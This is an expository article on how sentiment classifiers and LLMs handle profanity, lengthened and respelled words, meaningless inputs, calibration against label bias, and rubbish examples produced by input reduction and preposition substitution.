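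The errors for each label suggest a different explanation. A program that answered "somewhat negative" to everything would have these errors:

| System | Very positive | Somewhat positive | Neutral | Somewhat negative | Very negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with a count of vulgar words | 3.000 | 1.993 | 0.992 | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| Always "somewhat negative" | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The best system had apparently learned to give nearly every tweet the most common label. It labelled "so fucking excited" as negative. Cachola and colleagues attribute this to "fucking" usually appearing in negative phrases, such as "so fucking angry". But the system would probably have given that label to any tweet in the set, so the example is weak evidence of what it had learned about the word.

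They also trained the same kind of network on ordinary tweets from SemEval, a regular competition for language programs. Its average error was 0.52 points on the whole 2017 test set and 1.32 points on the 339 test tweets with vulgar words. Some of this gap may arise because swearing often goes with strong feelings, and a model that avoids extreme scores makes its largest errors at the ends of the scale. Still, the gap is large, and the model had few vulgar tweets to learn from, since only 4 percent of the 2016 SemEval tweets contained a vulgar word.

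No one appears to have published a count of swear words by label for SST-2 or IMDB, though both datasets are public and the count would be easy to produce. It should cover sentences as well as training items, because a single "damn" in a review could appear in several of SST-2's phrases. Without such a count, the claim that these datasets teach classifiers to treat profanity as negative is a reasonable guess.

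Labelling mistakes can also teach a classifier to treat swearing as negative. Surge AI, a company that sells data labelling, lists friendly comments that were labelled as anger in a training set, including "LETS FUCKING GOOOOO" and "A-fucking-men! :)". The company has an interest in the problem and picked the examples by hand, so they don't show how common such mistakes are. But a model that learns from them can misclassify cheerful swearing even if it fits its training data perfectly.

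The evidence is firmer for a related task, detecting toxic comments. The benchmark in *Critical Perspectives* (2023) includes 18 harmless comments with swear words, like "Holy fuck, I got the job!" Perspective, Google's toxicity detector, rated all 18 as toxic, and GPT-3, an LLM from 2020, rated 83 percent as toxic. Both systems seem to have relied heavily on the swear words. This doesn't show that they would get the sentiment wrong, since a comment can be both rude and positive.

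Two recent studies examine how language models handle slang, though neither measures sentiment. *Far Out* (2026) tested seven models with up to 8 billion parameters on 377 slang expressions from Australian and Indian English and found clear limits in their ability to identify the right expression in context. *How do Language Models Generate Slang* (Wu and Sun, 2025) compared slang produced by GPT-4o and Llama 3 with entries in the Online Slang Dictionary and found that the models' understanding of slang differs systematically from real usage. A model that misunderstands "far out" could easily misjudge the sentiment of a review that uses it.

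Unlike older classifiers, LLMs can also refuse to answer. In *What's Taboo for You?* (2025), a model asked to paraphrase sentences with slurs and other offensive terms occasionally refused when the language was extreme. Refusals may be rarer in sentiment classification, because assigning a label is a more innocuous request than rewriting a slur. If a company ignores any refusals that do occur, its results will leave out some of the angriest messages.

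### Lengthened words

Brody and Diakopoulos (2011), in *Cooooooooooooooollllllllllllll!!!!!!!!!!!!!!*, argue that repeated letters do in writing what a drawn-out or raised voice does in speech. They searched half a million tweets from March 2011. Their program reduced every run of a repeated letter to one letter and grouped the words that then matched, such as "nice" and "niiiice". It kept the groups in which at least one spelling had three of the same letter in a row, and treated the most frequent spelling in each as the normal one.

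By this method, 17 percent of the tweets contained a lengthened word. That is probably an overestimate, because the rules also put "god" in the same group as "good", and "too" with "to", so some ordinary words must have counted as variants. Under a stricter count, which included only dictionary words with at least two extra letters, the figure was 4.4 percent. This count leaves out common expressions that aren't in the dictionary, such as "lmaooo", so the true figure should be between the two.

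People tend to lengthen sentiment words in more ways than other words. Words on a standard sentiment list appeared in 2.41 different spellings on average, compared with 1.79 for other words. Words on the list made up 13 percent of the words with at least two spellings and 20 percent of those with at least five. The comparison doesn't adjust for word frequency, and frequent words have more chances to appear in an unusual spelling, so part of the difference may reflect how common the sentiment words are.

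A program that relies on a word list will miss "cooool" unless it first reduces the word to "cool". When Brody and Diakopoulos matched the lengthened forms to the list, they found 12,105 more sentiment words, in 2.3 percent of the tweets. But turning "nooooo" into "no" removes the emphasis, as *Towards robust word embeddings for noisy texts* (2019) points out. Shortening words is usually still helpful for a two-label classifier, because the label depends on the direction of the feeling and not its strength. It is less helpful with five labels, or in a mixed review such as "good acting but the plot is baaaaad", where the emphasis indicates which opinion matters more.

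Wang and Dragut (2026), in *The Overlooked Repetitive Lengthening Form in Sentiment Analysis*, carried out the largest test of language models on this kind of writing. They gathered 850,000 sentences with repeated letters or repeated punctuation ("love!!!!"), mostly from reviews of books, electronics, restaurants and hotels. The models saw one sentence and had to predict whether the whole review was positive or negative. For comparison, they also saw a sentence without lengthening from the same review. These are the accuracies in percent, before any training on the new data:

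| Reader | Sentence with lengthening | Sentence without |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 85.9 | 84.4 |
| GPT-2 | 79.6 | 77.6 |
| T5 | 83.2 | 81.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 76.3 | 70.4 |
| GPT-4 | 86.3 | 86.2 |
| People (200 of each) | 90.0 | 85.5 |

Lengthening thus tends to occur in sentences that reveal the reviewer's verdict. But the two columns contain different sentences, so the extra letters may have contributed nothing. In "I loooove my new phone case", the word "love" would be enough to classify the sentence even with its normal spelling. To isolate the effect of lengthening, the researchers would have had to compare "loooove" with "love" in the same sentence.

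All five models were less accurate on sentences with repeated letters than on those with repeated punctuation. RoBERTa scored 83.6 percent on repeated letters and 86.7 percent on repeated punctuation, and GPT-4 scored 82.4 and 87.7 percent. Tokenization may explain the gap, since it leaves the word intact in "love!!!!" but breaks up "loooove". The two sets again contain different sentences, however, which could also affect the scores.

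Wang and Dragut also estimated how important the lengthened word was to each model's output, as a share of the total for the sentence. For words with repeated letters, the share was 0.10 for RoBERTa and 0.34 for GPT-4. After fine-tuning on the new sentences, RoBERTa was more accurate than GPT-4, at 91.6 percent overall, but its share for these words rose only to 0.14. Wang and Dragut suspect that RoBERTa gets the right answers for the wrong reasons.

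However, the two shares come from different measurements. For RoBERTa, the researchers deleted each word and recorded how much the model's error changed. For GPT-4, they asked the model to rate each word's importance from 1 to 5. These ratings may match people's intuitions, and human judges approved of them more often, but they aren't evidence of what determined the model's label. Both methods also treat the word as a whole, so neither separates the importance of "love" from that of the extra letters.

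Some evidence suggests that LLMs register unusual spellings instead of just correcting them. In *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter*, Nguyen and Rosseel (2025) showed people and LLMs pairs of tweets that differed in the spelling of one word, such as "nvr" and "never". The people and LLMs rated how formal each tweet was, how careful its writer seemed and how old the writer might be. Their ratings generally correlated strongly, though the correlation varied with the type of spelling. A model that can infer that the writer of "funnnn" is young and relaxed may well detect the enthusiasm too, but Nguyen and Rosseel didn't test for sentiment.

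### Masked words and numbers in place of letters

Writers respell words to avoid a platform's filter ("a55"), attract attention ("brooooooo") or play on words ("repubLIEcan"), according to the instructions for human judges in *NoisyHate* (2023), a collection of respelled words from online comments. Avoiding a filter has little to do with sentiment, but "repubLIEcan" adds an insult that the normal spelling doesn't contain.

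*CRYPTEXT* (Le, Ye and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter searches with and without respellings such as "democRATs". Including the respellings raised the share of negative tweets from 67 to 87 percent for "democrats", from 66 to 84 percent for "republicans" and from 46 to 61 percent for "vaccine".

The respellings are clearly associated with hostility, but the combined percentages can't describe Twitter as a whole. Even if every tweet with a respelling had been negative, such tweets would have had to make up 60 percent of the combined results to raise the negative share from 67 to 87 percent. Spellings like "democRATs" aren't that common on Twitter, so these tweets were probably far overrepresented in the search results. Le and colleagues also don't explain how they determined the sentiment.

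Cleaning up the text can therefore remove evidence of sentiment. A spelling corrector that changes "democRATs" to "democrats" deletes the insult. An "uncased" model, such as a common version of BERT, also deletes it, because the model converts text to lower case before dividing it into tokens. But leaving respellings in place can also cause errors. Google's sentiment service became less accurate when Le and colleagues inserted respellings that people had actually used.

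Masking a swear word seems to weaken its effect on human readers. Lafreniere, in *The Power of Profanity*, used six experiments and data from Yelp and Amazon to study swearing in product reviews. Swear words changed readers' attitudes even when compared with synonyms, as when a dishwasher was "damn quiet" rather than "super quiet". The University of Alberta's summary of the research, also titled *The Power of Profanity*, attributes this to what readers infer from the word about the reviewer and the product. The effect was stronger for "damn" and even for "darn" than for "d*mn", and it disappeared in reviews with many swear words. Ideally, a classifier would treat "d*mn" as a weaker "damn". This is difficult for BERT because its tokenizer splits text at punctuation marks, so the model never receives "d*mn" as a single word.

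*Lost in Translation* (2025), a blog post from the security company SpecterOps, reports a small test of number-for-letter spelling. The test used a sentence that disagrees with a book and changed its strongest words, so that "strongly disagree" became "str0ng1y disagr33". A DistilBERT model fine-tuned on SST-2 gave nearly the same answer for both versions. BERTweet, a model for tweets, switched from negative to neutral. A third model did not classify even the original as negative. In the same test on a Spanish translation, three Spanish models all moved away from "negative".

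One sentence per language is too little to rank the models, and the altered Spanish sentence also contains a stray letter unrelated to the numbers. DistilBERT's answer may have stayed the same because the model recognised "disagr33", or because it tends to answer "negative" whenever it doesn't recognise the important words. Repeating the trial with a positive sentence would distinguish these explanations, which is also why the four-sentence test needs both positive and negative sentences.

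Programs that look for disguised swear words can also find them where there are none. In an informal test of a popular free profanity detector, a programmer found within about ten minutes that it flagged "asdfasdf asdf", "son of a" and "censor this" as profane. "Son of a" is easy to explain, because a swear word often follows it. The gibberish is harder to explain. Random letters may resemble the masked and misspelled swear words in the training data, or the detector may tend to label text as profane when there is little evidence either way. The programmer published only phrases that fooled the detector and didn't count the nonsense that it let through. The test also concerned profanity, so it doesn't show how a sentiment classifier would treat the same letters.

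## What a classifier answers when the text says nothing

The profanity detector that flagged "asdfasdf asdf" had no meaningful words to judge. A sentiment classifier has the same problem when someone enters "asdf qwerty" as a film review.

The string neither praises nor criticises anything, so a classifier with a neutral label should choose that label. Rejecting the text as unreadable would be even better. For a two-label classifier, the target of 0.50 is appropriate only if praise and complaints are equally common. If 80 percent of a company's messages are complaints, a reasonable guess for an unreadable message is "negative" with 80 percent confidence. SST-2 and IMDB contain roughly equal numbers of positive and negative texts, so 0.50 is a fair reference point for models tested on them.

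### Four sources of a non-neutral answer

Part of the problem is that a two-label classifier has to choose a label. It outputs "positive" whether the probability is 0.501 or 0.999, so the label alone reveals very little about the model's confidence. Training without neutral texts adds to the problem, and BERT failed nearly all of CheckList's neutral sentences. A different question format removes the forced choice. *Machine individuality* (2026) prompts a model to rate how positive a word is from 0 to 3 and, separately, how negative it is, so "asdf" could score zero on both.

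The model may also have a bias toward one label, whatever the text. In a linear model, this bias is the constant in every score. In an LLM, it can arise because one label word is more common than the other in ordinary writing.

Nonsense may have associations for a classifier, through the weight of UNK (the unknown-word token) in a word-level model or through word fragments in a subword model. Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) give two examples from invented Italian words in *Pseudowords as probes*. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", a real Italian ending meaning "small". It splits "silargloipe" into "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe", none of which is a meaningful part of an Italian word. An ending like "etta" could affect a sentiment score even though the whole word means nothing.

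The wording of an LLM's prompt, the examples in it and their order can also bias the model towards one label before it reaches the text.

### Telling the sources apart

A single nonsense string can't separate these effects, but many strings and more than one prompt can. In this invented example, an LLM classifies four strings with each of two prompts. The numbers are the log-odds of "positive":

| String | Prompt A | Prompt B | Average |
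|---|---|---|---|
| asdf qwerty | +1.4 | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| blorf nank | +0.7 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| zxv kjpw | +1.0 | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| disnag murt | +0.1 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Average | +0.8 | −0.2 | +0.3 |

The overall average of +0.3 estimates the model's leaning. Prompt A adds 0.5 and prompt B subtracts 0.5. "Asdf qwerty" scores 0.6 above the overall average, and that difference must come from its letters or fragments. With prompt A, the three effects add up to +1.4, a probability of 0.80. Someone who tried only this string and this prompt might conclude that the model leans strongly towards "positive", although the leaning accounts for less than a quarter of the score.

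Real effects won't add up so neatly, and four strings are too few. If the scores of individual strings have a standard deviation of 0.6, the average of 20 strings still has a standard error of about 0.13. The average may also include an effect shared by all gibberish, which can be revealed by comparing it with the scores for an empty text and for random dictionary words. Changing the label words, for instance to "good" and "bad", shows how much the classifier's leaning depends on them.

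A word-level model needs a different test, because it receives the same two UNK tokens for "asdf qwerty" and "blorf nank". The tester can change the number of unknown words instead. Suppose a linear model has a constant of +0.2 and gives UNK a weight of −0.3. One unknown word produces log-odds of −0.1, which is close to undecided. Ten produce −2.8, and the probability of "positive" falls to 0.06. A score that stayed the same at every length would have come from the constant alone.

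### The "N/A" test

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, used a test of this kind to correct the predictions of LLMs. They gave GPT-3 a prompt with one review labelled negative, "Subpar acting", and one labelled positive, "Beautiful film", followed by a text to label. When that text was "N/A", GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 61.8 percent.

Zhao and colleagues call "N/A" a content-free input and attribute such results to three biases. The model favours the label that occurs most often among the examples (majority label bias), labels near the end of the prompt (recency bias), and label words that are frequent in ordinary text (common token bias). When three positive examples were followed by one negative, a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters labelled nearly 90 percent of the SST-2 test sentences negative, so recency bias outweighed majority label bias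 in this case. Common token bias appears most clearly in a task with 14 topics, where GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist" although the topics were equally common.

These biases can make an LLM look much better or worse at sentiment than it is. For one set of four SST-2 examples, changing only their order raised the smaller model's accuracy from 54.3 to 93.4 percent. The score for "N/A" measures the combined effect of all three biases. Separating them would require changing the balance of the examples, their order and the label words one at a time.

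The correction divides each label's probability by the probability that the same label received for "N/A":

corrected score of a label = P(label for the review) / P(label for "N/A")

The model then outputs the label with the higher corrected score. Suppose "N/A" gets 0.60 for positive and 0.40 for negative, and a review gets 0.55 and 0.45:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for "N/A" | 0.60 | 0.40 |
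| Probability for the review | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Corrected score | 0.92 | 1.13 |

The label changes from positive to negative. The review scored above 0.50 for "positive", but a text with no content scored higher, so the review's words must have counted as evidence against "positive".

With two labels, the correction is the same as moving the threshold for "positive" from 0.50 to the score of "N/A", which is 0.60 here. It subtracts the log-odds of "N/A" from those of the review, which in this example gives 0.20 − 0.41, or about −0.2. Every review's log-odds shift by the same amount, so only reviews that scored between 0.50 and 0.60 change labels here.

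With one of their SST-2 prompts, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 gave many negative reviews a high probability of being positive. Raising the threshold for a positive label to 0.68 would have made the model 94 percent accurate, so it was separating positive from negative reviews well, but the threshold was too low.

### What the correction did for real reviews

In the main experiments, Zhao and colleagues averaged the scores of three inputs: "N/A", an empty text and the marker that stands for a hidden word in BERT's training. They repeated each test with five random sets of examples. These are the average accuracies on SST-2, in percent:

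| Examples in the prompt | 2.7 billion parameters, uncorrected | Corrected | 175 billion parameters, uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.2 | 71.4 | 71.6 | 75.8 |
| 1 | 67.3 | 79.1 | 93.3 | 94.7 |
| 4 | 59.1 | 79.9 | 93.6 | 94.3 |
| 8 | 54.0 | 82.0 | 95.6 | 95.3 |

Without the correction, the smaller model got worse as the number of examples rose from one to eight, and with eight it was barely better than guessing. The correction added 28 points there. The larger model gained almost nothing from the correction once it had an example, presumably because it was already so accurate that few reviews were near the boundary.

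The large gains for the smaller model suggest that much the same preference for "positive" that GPT-3 showed on "N/A" was distorting the model's labels for real reviews. If the preference had been specific to "N/A", subtracting it from the scores of real reviews would have made them less accurate.

Other meaningless inputs also worked, but not equally well. In a test with one example in the prompt, accuracy on SST-2 was 66.5 percent without correction. Correcting with "N/A" alone raised it to 74.2 percent, with the word "the" to 69.1 percent, and with the random letters "dasjhasjkdhjskdhds" to 79.3 percent. The three-input average gave 79.0 percent, higher than any of those three inputs alone. Inputs truly free of content would all have produced the same correction and the same accuracy, so at least some of these must have had associations of their own.

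Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers*, examined how much of the leaning comes from the prompt and the label words. They tested FlanT5, a model trained to follow instructions, with six prompts and 25 pairs of label words, which makes 150 combinations for each dataset. They corrected each combination with the score of an empty text. These are the average accuracies, with standard deviations across the combinations:

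| Reviews | Uncorrected | Corrected with an empty text | Best possible threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.4 ± 12.7 | 92.1 ± 3.2 | 93.5 ± 2.7 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 78.8 ± 14.0 | 89.1 ± 3.8 | 91.2 ± 1.5 |
| Amazon | 86.0 ± 13.8 | 95.0 ± 1.8 | 96.1 ± 0.7 |

The last column gives results for the best threshold, found using the correct labels, so no correction that only moves the threshold can do better. Correcting with the empty text came within about two points of those results, so most of the difference between good and bad combinations was a shift towards one label. But FlanT5's training had included many similar tasks, and other models may handle some prompts less well.

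### Is "N/A" really free of content?

*Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) argues that "N/A" isn't neutral. On three sets of reviews, including SST-2, correcting GPT-J, an open LLM with 6 billion parameters, using its answer to "N/A" made it favour "positive" slightly more than before. Repeating "N/A" in a longer string strengthened the effect. The same number of random English words caused no such shift.

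The shift towards "positive" implies that "N/A" leans negative. Dividing by a baseline pushes every review away from the label the baseline favours, so an input that makes "negative" look too likely causes an overcorrection towards "positive". This is compatible with the 61.8 percent that GPT-3 gave "positive" in the earlier example, because that prompt ended with a positive review, which could have outweighed a mildly negative association of "N/A".

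Fei and colleagues also found a bias that neither "N/A" nor random English words can detect, which they call domain-label bias. It comes from the kind of text in the task. They gave GPT-J random words from a collection of tweets, about half of which were hateful, and asked it to choose between "hate" and "neutral". The average probability of "hate" was 0.95, whereas random English words produced no preference. They measure the bias as half the sum of the differences between the two sets of probabilities:

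bias = ½ Σ |P(label for random English words) − P(label for random words from the task)|

If the English words score 0.50 for each label, the bias here is ½ × (0.45 + 0.45) = 0.45, close to the maximum of 0.50 for that starting point. The measured bias was small on SST-2 but larger for poems and financial statements.

Their solution is to replace "N/A" with random words from the task's own texts. They put all the words of the unlabelled test texts together, draw as many as an average text contains, and have the model classify the result. They do this 20 times and divide by the average probabilities. These are the macro-F1 scores with eight examples in the prompt:

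| Model and dataset | Uncorrected | Corrected with content-free inputs such as "N/A" | Corrected with random words from the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, SST-2 | 91.0 | 90.8 | 94.0 |
| GPT-3, SST-2 | 96.0 | 96.4 | 96.3 |
| GPT-J, five-label SST | 28.9 | 40.8 | 40.3 |
| GPT-J, hateful tweets | 32.8 | 36.4 | 61.2 |

For film reviews with two labels, the choice of correction matters little. With five labels, either correction is much better than none. The hateful tweets are the only row where random words from the task do much better. Correcting with "N/A" can also lower the score. When Fei and colleagues used a large version of RoBERTa without fine-tuning, it scored 82.5 on SST-2 uncorrected, 79.4 with "N/A" and 87.2 with random words from the task.

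Random words from film reviews are not free of content, since they include words like "dull" and "beautiful". The method relies on positive and negative words roughly cancelling out over 20 samples. That is reasonable for a balanced dataset but not for a company whose messages are mostly complaints. Words drawn from those messages would score as negative because many of them are negative, and dividing by their average score would make the classifier label some mild complaints as positive.

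*Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) shows that using meaningless input to correct a model can fail badly when a task involves two texts. In one such task, the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. If both are "N/A", they match, and the model tends to treat the second as following from the first. For a small version of PaLM 2, a Google LLM, correcting with "N/A" lowered accuracy on this task from 81.2 to 56.9 percent. Correcting with random words lowered it to 65.6 percent, possibly because the model found accidental connections between them.

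On SST-2, where each input is a single text, the "N/A" correction raised the same model's accuracy from 93.6 to 95.5 percent, so the objection doesn't apply to ordinary sentiment classification. It might apply to a prompt that gives both a review and a product feature and asks for the reviewer's opinion of that feature, but Zhou and colleagues did not test such a prompt.

They propose averaging the model's probabilities over a batch of real texts, rather than using meaningless text, and dividing by that average. The method scored 95.4 percent on SST-2 and 82.5 percent on the question task, and about ten unlabelled texts were enough for good results. But the average reflects what people wrote as well as the model's leaning, so this method has the same difficulty with a company that receives mostly complaints. A meaningless input has an advantage there because its score doesn't depend on how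 satisfied the customers are.

### Models trained to follow instructions

Most of these experiments used models that had learned only to continue text. Current LLMs are also trained to follow instructions, which appears to weaken the case for "N/A". *Beyond Performance* (Reif and Schwartz, 2024) tested ten models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon families on 279 tasks. It measured label bias by how far a model's average label probabilities were from equal, and by how unevenly its accuracy was spread over the labels (the standard deviation of the per-label accuracies divided by the overall accuracy).

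With zero or two examples in the prompt, every model scored at least 0.6 on the second measure. A two-label model would score 0.6 if it classified 96 percent of the positive texts correctly but 24 percent of the negative ones. With eight examples, the score fell to about 0.4, and adding more helped little.

Correcting with "N/A" and similar inputs made the bias substantially worse in the instruction-trained models and improved their performance little or not at all. Reif and Schwartz suspect that instruction training seldom includes placeholders or random words, so the models' response to such input is a poor guide to how they treat normal text. Their own method uses the examples already in the prompt. It removes one example at a time, has the model classify it using the others, and takes the average of the results as the baseline. With 8 or 16 examples, this reduced bias more than "N/A"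 or random words did.

They also found less majority label bias than Zhao and colleagues did. The balance of the examples made little difference unless more than three quarters had the same label.

The 279 tasks cover much more than sentiment, and the models date from 2023 and have at most 40 billion parameters, so the leading LLMs of 2026 may not have the same leanings. But size alone may not remove them. The larger Llama 2 models had more even accuracy, but in most settings their average probabilities were no closer to equal. An LLM that can answer freely might also reply that "asdf qwerty" expresses no sentiment. Its leaning would then be visible only when a prompt or program forces it to choose.

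### People also react to invented words

So far, we have counted any score other than 0.50 as a fault. Such a score is less clearly a fault if people also find some meaningless words more pleasant than others.

*Valence without meaning* (Gatti, Raveling and colleagues, 2024) showed 167 people lists of six pseudowords, invented words that follow English spelling patterns. From each list, participants picked the word that felt most positive and the one that felt most negative. They tended to favour "floal", for example, and to dislike "divords". Each of the 1,500 pseudowords appeared 30 times. To measure agreement, the researchers split the participants at random into two groups and calculated a score for every word in each group. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.59.

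The correlation of 0.59 between groups is moderate, and it implies much less agreement between individuals. Each group judged a word about 15 times, so by the standard formula for combining ratings, the correlation between single judgements is only about 0.09. Most of one person's reaction to an invented word is therefore personal or random. Agreement may also be higher here than for ordinary gibberish, because Gatti and colleagues chose many words that a computer model had predicted to be very pleasant or unpleasant.

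To find out what the reactions depend on, they used statistical models trained on people's ratings of about 13,800 real words. Letter counts alone predicted a pseudoword's rating with a correlation of 0.42. The ratings of the real words with the most similar spelling predicted it with a correlation of 0.33, and combining the two gave 0.49. For real words, letter counts gave a correlation of only 0.11, while a model that also used meaning reached 0.80.

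In another experiment, 101 people also had to write definitions for the words they chose. Similar real words then became the best single predictor, at 0.40, but the ratings remained close to those from the first experiment. Some readers may have reacted to "divords" because it looks like "divorce".

Sabbatino, Troiano and colleagues (2022), in *"splink" is happy and "phrouth" is scary*, found similar agreement about specific emotions. Their participants compared 272 nonsense words and 68 real words. For joy, the correlation between two halves of the judgements was 0.72 for nonsense words and 0.87 for real ones. For surprise, it was 0.60 and 0.71. The most joyful nonsense word was "juy", one letter away from "joy", and the most frightening was "phrouth". A neural network trained on the emotions of real words predicted these ratings only weakly, with a correlation of 0.17.

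People may also lean one way when they read gibberish. In *When the meaningless make sense*, Martínez-Tomás, Guasch and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of 4,800 Spanish pseudowords, made by altering real words, on a scale from 1 (very unhappy) to 9 (very happy). Some, such as "jeroloda", made from "relojero" ("clockmaker"), contained neither a real root nor a real ending. Pseudowords of this kind had an average rating of 3.92, well below the midpoint of 5, while real words averaged 5.38. Their ratings were also unrelated to those of the words they came from. If the same people had had to choose between "positive" and "negative", many would probably have chosen "negative".

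Even "asdf qwerty" may not be entirely neutral. *The QWERTY Effect* reports that people rated 1,600 pseudowords slightly higher when more of the letters were on the right side of the keyboard. Ratings rose by 0.027 points on a nine-point scale for each letter by which the right side outnumbered the left. Nine of the ten letters in "asdf qwerty" are on the left, which would lower its rating by about 0.2 points. The effect is tiny, and it may not apply to such a string because the experiment used pronounceable single syllables.

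These studies show that a non-neutral score for an invented word isn't automatically an error. It could still be one, because the classifier's reactions might have nothing in common with people's. Only one of these studies directly compares people with current types of LLM, and it tests meaning rather than pleasantness. Chen and colleagues asked which of two invented Italian words was closer in meaning to a real word. GPT-4o's answers matched those of individual Italian speakers 50 to 54 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The answers from FastText, a much simpler program that represents a word through its short runs of letters, matched theirs 66 percent of the time. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all three runs for 32 percent of the questions, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance.

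The classifier's confidence also matters. A probability of 0.60 for "floal" would be consistent with a weak preference that only some readers share, whereas 0.99 would mean the classifier is nearly certain about a word on which readers barely agree.

Even a score that matches readers' reactions may be wrong about the writer's opinion. How pleasant a string sounds is evidence of whether its writer enjoyed the film only if the writer chose it for its sound. A critic who calls the acting "phlumpy" probably did, so a negative score would be reasonable. When someone runs a hand across the keyboard, the letters don't indicate what they thought of the film.

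## Predictions that survive when the text is made meaningless

Researchers can test a classifier with a string that never had a meaning, such as "asdf qwerty", or with a real review that they have damaged until readers can't make sense of it. If the classifier gives the damaged review the same label as the original, with the same confidence, it has a fault called excessive invariance. This is the opposite of typo sensitivity, because the text has changed so much that the label, or at least the confidence, should have changed too.

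One model can have both faults. In the earlier invented word-count example, a typo in "beautiful" changed the prediction for "a dull plot but beautiful photography" from positive to negative. The same model gives "photography but a beautiful plot dull" and "dull beautiful" the same score as the original sentence. Its score depends only on the words "dull" and "beautiful", so a typo in either can change the score, but reordering the sentence or deleting the other words has no effect.

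In neural networks, too, one typo can change more predictions than shuffling every word. In Pruthi and colleagues' experiment, a single typo, chosen to cause an error, changed about half of BERT's correct predictions on SST. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, put all the words of SST-2 sentences in random order. On average, 84 percent of the correct predictions of BERT, RoBERTa and a related network, ALBERT, stayed the same. The contrast is exaggerated because the typos were chosen to do harm, while the shuffling was random.

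Excessive invariance can also occur when only one word changes. *Gradient-Based Word Substitution for Obstinate Adversarial Examples Generation in Language Models* (2023) describes a search for word swaps that change a text's meaning but not the prediction, such as replacing "yoga" with "burg" in "The women are doing yoga".

### Deleting words until almost nothing is left

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, developed a method called input reduction, which deletes the words that a model seems not to need. They define the importance of a word as the confidence that the model loses without it:

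importance of a word = P(label for the text) − P(label for the text without the word)

The label here is the model's original prediction, whether or not it was right. The procedure has three steps:

1. Calculate the importance of every word that is left.
2. Delete the least important word.
3. Run the model again. If the label is the same, return to step 1. If it has changed, put the last word back and stop.

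The researchers estimate importance from gradients to save time. They also explore up to five alternative deletions at each step, which helps them find the shortest text that keeps the label.

The words left at the end can be ones that seem unimportant. In a reading test, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", yet the model still found the right answer in the passage, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On average, questions about passages and questions about pictures were each reduced to 2.3 words, and sentences in an inference task to 1.5. When people were given the reduced text, their score on the passage questions fell from 81 to 32, and their accuracy on the picture questions fell from 76 to 41 percent.

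Feng and colleagues offer two explanations, one of which is overconfidence. Training rewards a model for assigning a high probability to the correct label of a real text, but it doesn't train the model to lower its confidence when a text is damaged. The researchers call the shortened texts rubbish examples, a term from image recognition for inputs that people would not assign to any class but that a model labels with high confidence. Too much training doesn't seem to be the cause, because versions of the model saved earlier in training behaved the same way.

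Overconfidence explains why the probabilities stay high, but a second property, called second-order sensitivity, helps to explain why the remaining words look so arbitrary. It means that the importance of each word can change sharply when another word is deleted. In one question, "advertisement" was the most important word at the second step and the least important at the third. The program can therefore delete a word that readers need because the model gives it little weight at that step. In a question about where the Broncos practised, it deleted "Broncos" first.

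For sentiment, Feng and colleagues say only that they got similar results on IMDB reviews. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Annealing Genetic-based Preposition Substitution for Text Rubbish Example Generation*, give figures for SST-2 and for MR, another collection of film reviews. On SST-2, input reduction deleted 79 percent of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, but BERT's average confidence fell only from 99.3 to 98.9 percent. On MR, it deleted 92 percent of them, and confidence fell from 99.7 to 98.3 percent. The confidence of a small convolutional network fell further on SST-2, from 87.6 to 70.3 percent.

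These samples may make the networks' predictions look more stable than they are. BERT labelled 98.8 percent of the SST-2 examples correctly, far more than it usually does on test sentences, and the examples averaged only 8.4 words. Both figures suggest the examples were phrases from the training data, on which a model tends to be especially confident.

The shortened reviews also often make sense. One review describes Chicago as "completely joyful in its execution". Input reduction left only "joyful", which the model labelled positive with 99 percent confidence, and most readers would choose the same label. A single word can still express an opinion, whereas a question about what Tesla bought can't be understood once it is reduced to "did". Input reduction is therefore weaker evidence of a fault in sentiment classification than in question answering.

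### Reviews full of prepositions

Li and colleagues wanted rubbish examples without such giveaways, so they replaced words with prepositions instead of deleting them. For each noun, verb, adjective or adverb, their program tries 37 prepositions and picks the one that gives the original label the highest probability. To choose which words to replace, it keeps 40 versions of the review and combines and alters them over 15 rounds, favouring versions with many replaced words and high confidence. It occasionally accepts a worse version so that the search doesn't get stuck.

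A review that called a film "a tour de force" was changed to one that begins "It's a among de among, among and among so among". Nine of the altered review's 18 words are "among". The model's confidence that the review was positive rose from 92 to 94 percent.

Confidence often rose in the full tests too. RoBERTa's average confidence on MR rose from 94.4 to 98.4 percent with about 95 percent of the content words replaced. BERT's rose from 99.3 to 99.6 percent on SST-2 but fell from 99.7 to 98.6 percent on MR.

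The program chose the prepositions for their effect on the model's confidence, which makes the rise less remarkable. There are about 130 trillion ways to fill nine places from a list of 37 words. Unless a two-label classifier gives all nonsense a probability near 0.50, some of those combinations will get the desired label with high confidence. "Among" may also have a slight positive association for the model, perhaps from phrases like "among the year's best", and the effect of nine copies could add up. Like worst-case accuracy, the result shows what a search can find rather than how a model treats typical nonsense. Li and colleagues report no comparison with randomly inserted prepositions, which would have given some idea of the typical case, and they did not ask people to label the altered reviews.

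Most of the altered texts made to fool BERT also kept their labels when the researchers gave them to RoBERTa, ALBERT and DistilBERT, so the texts don't seem to depend only on quirks of one network.

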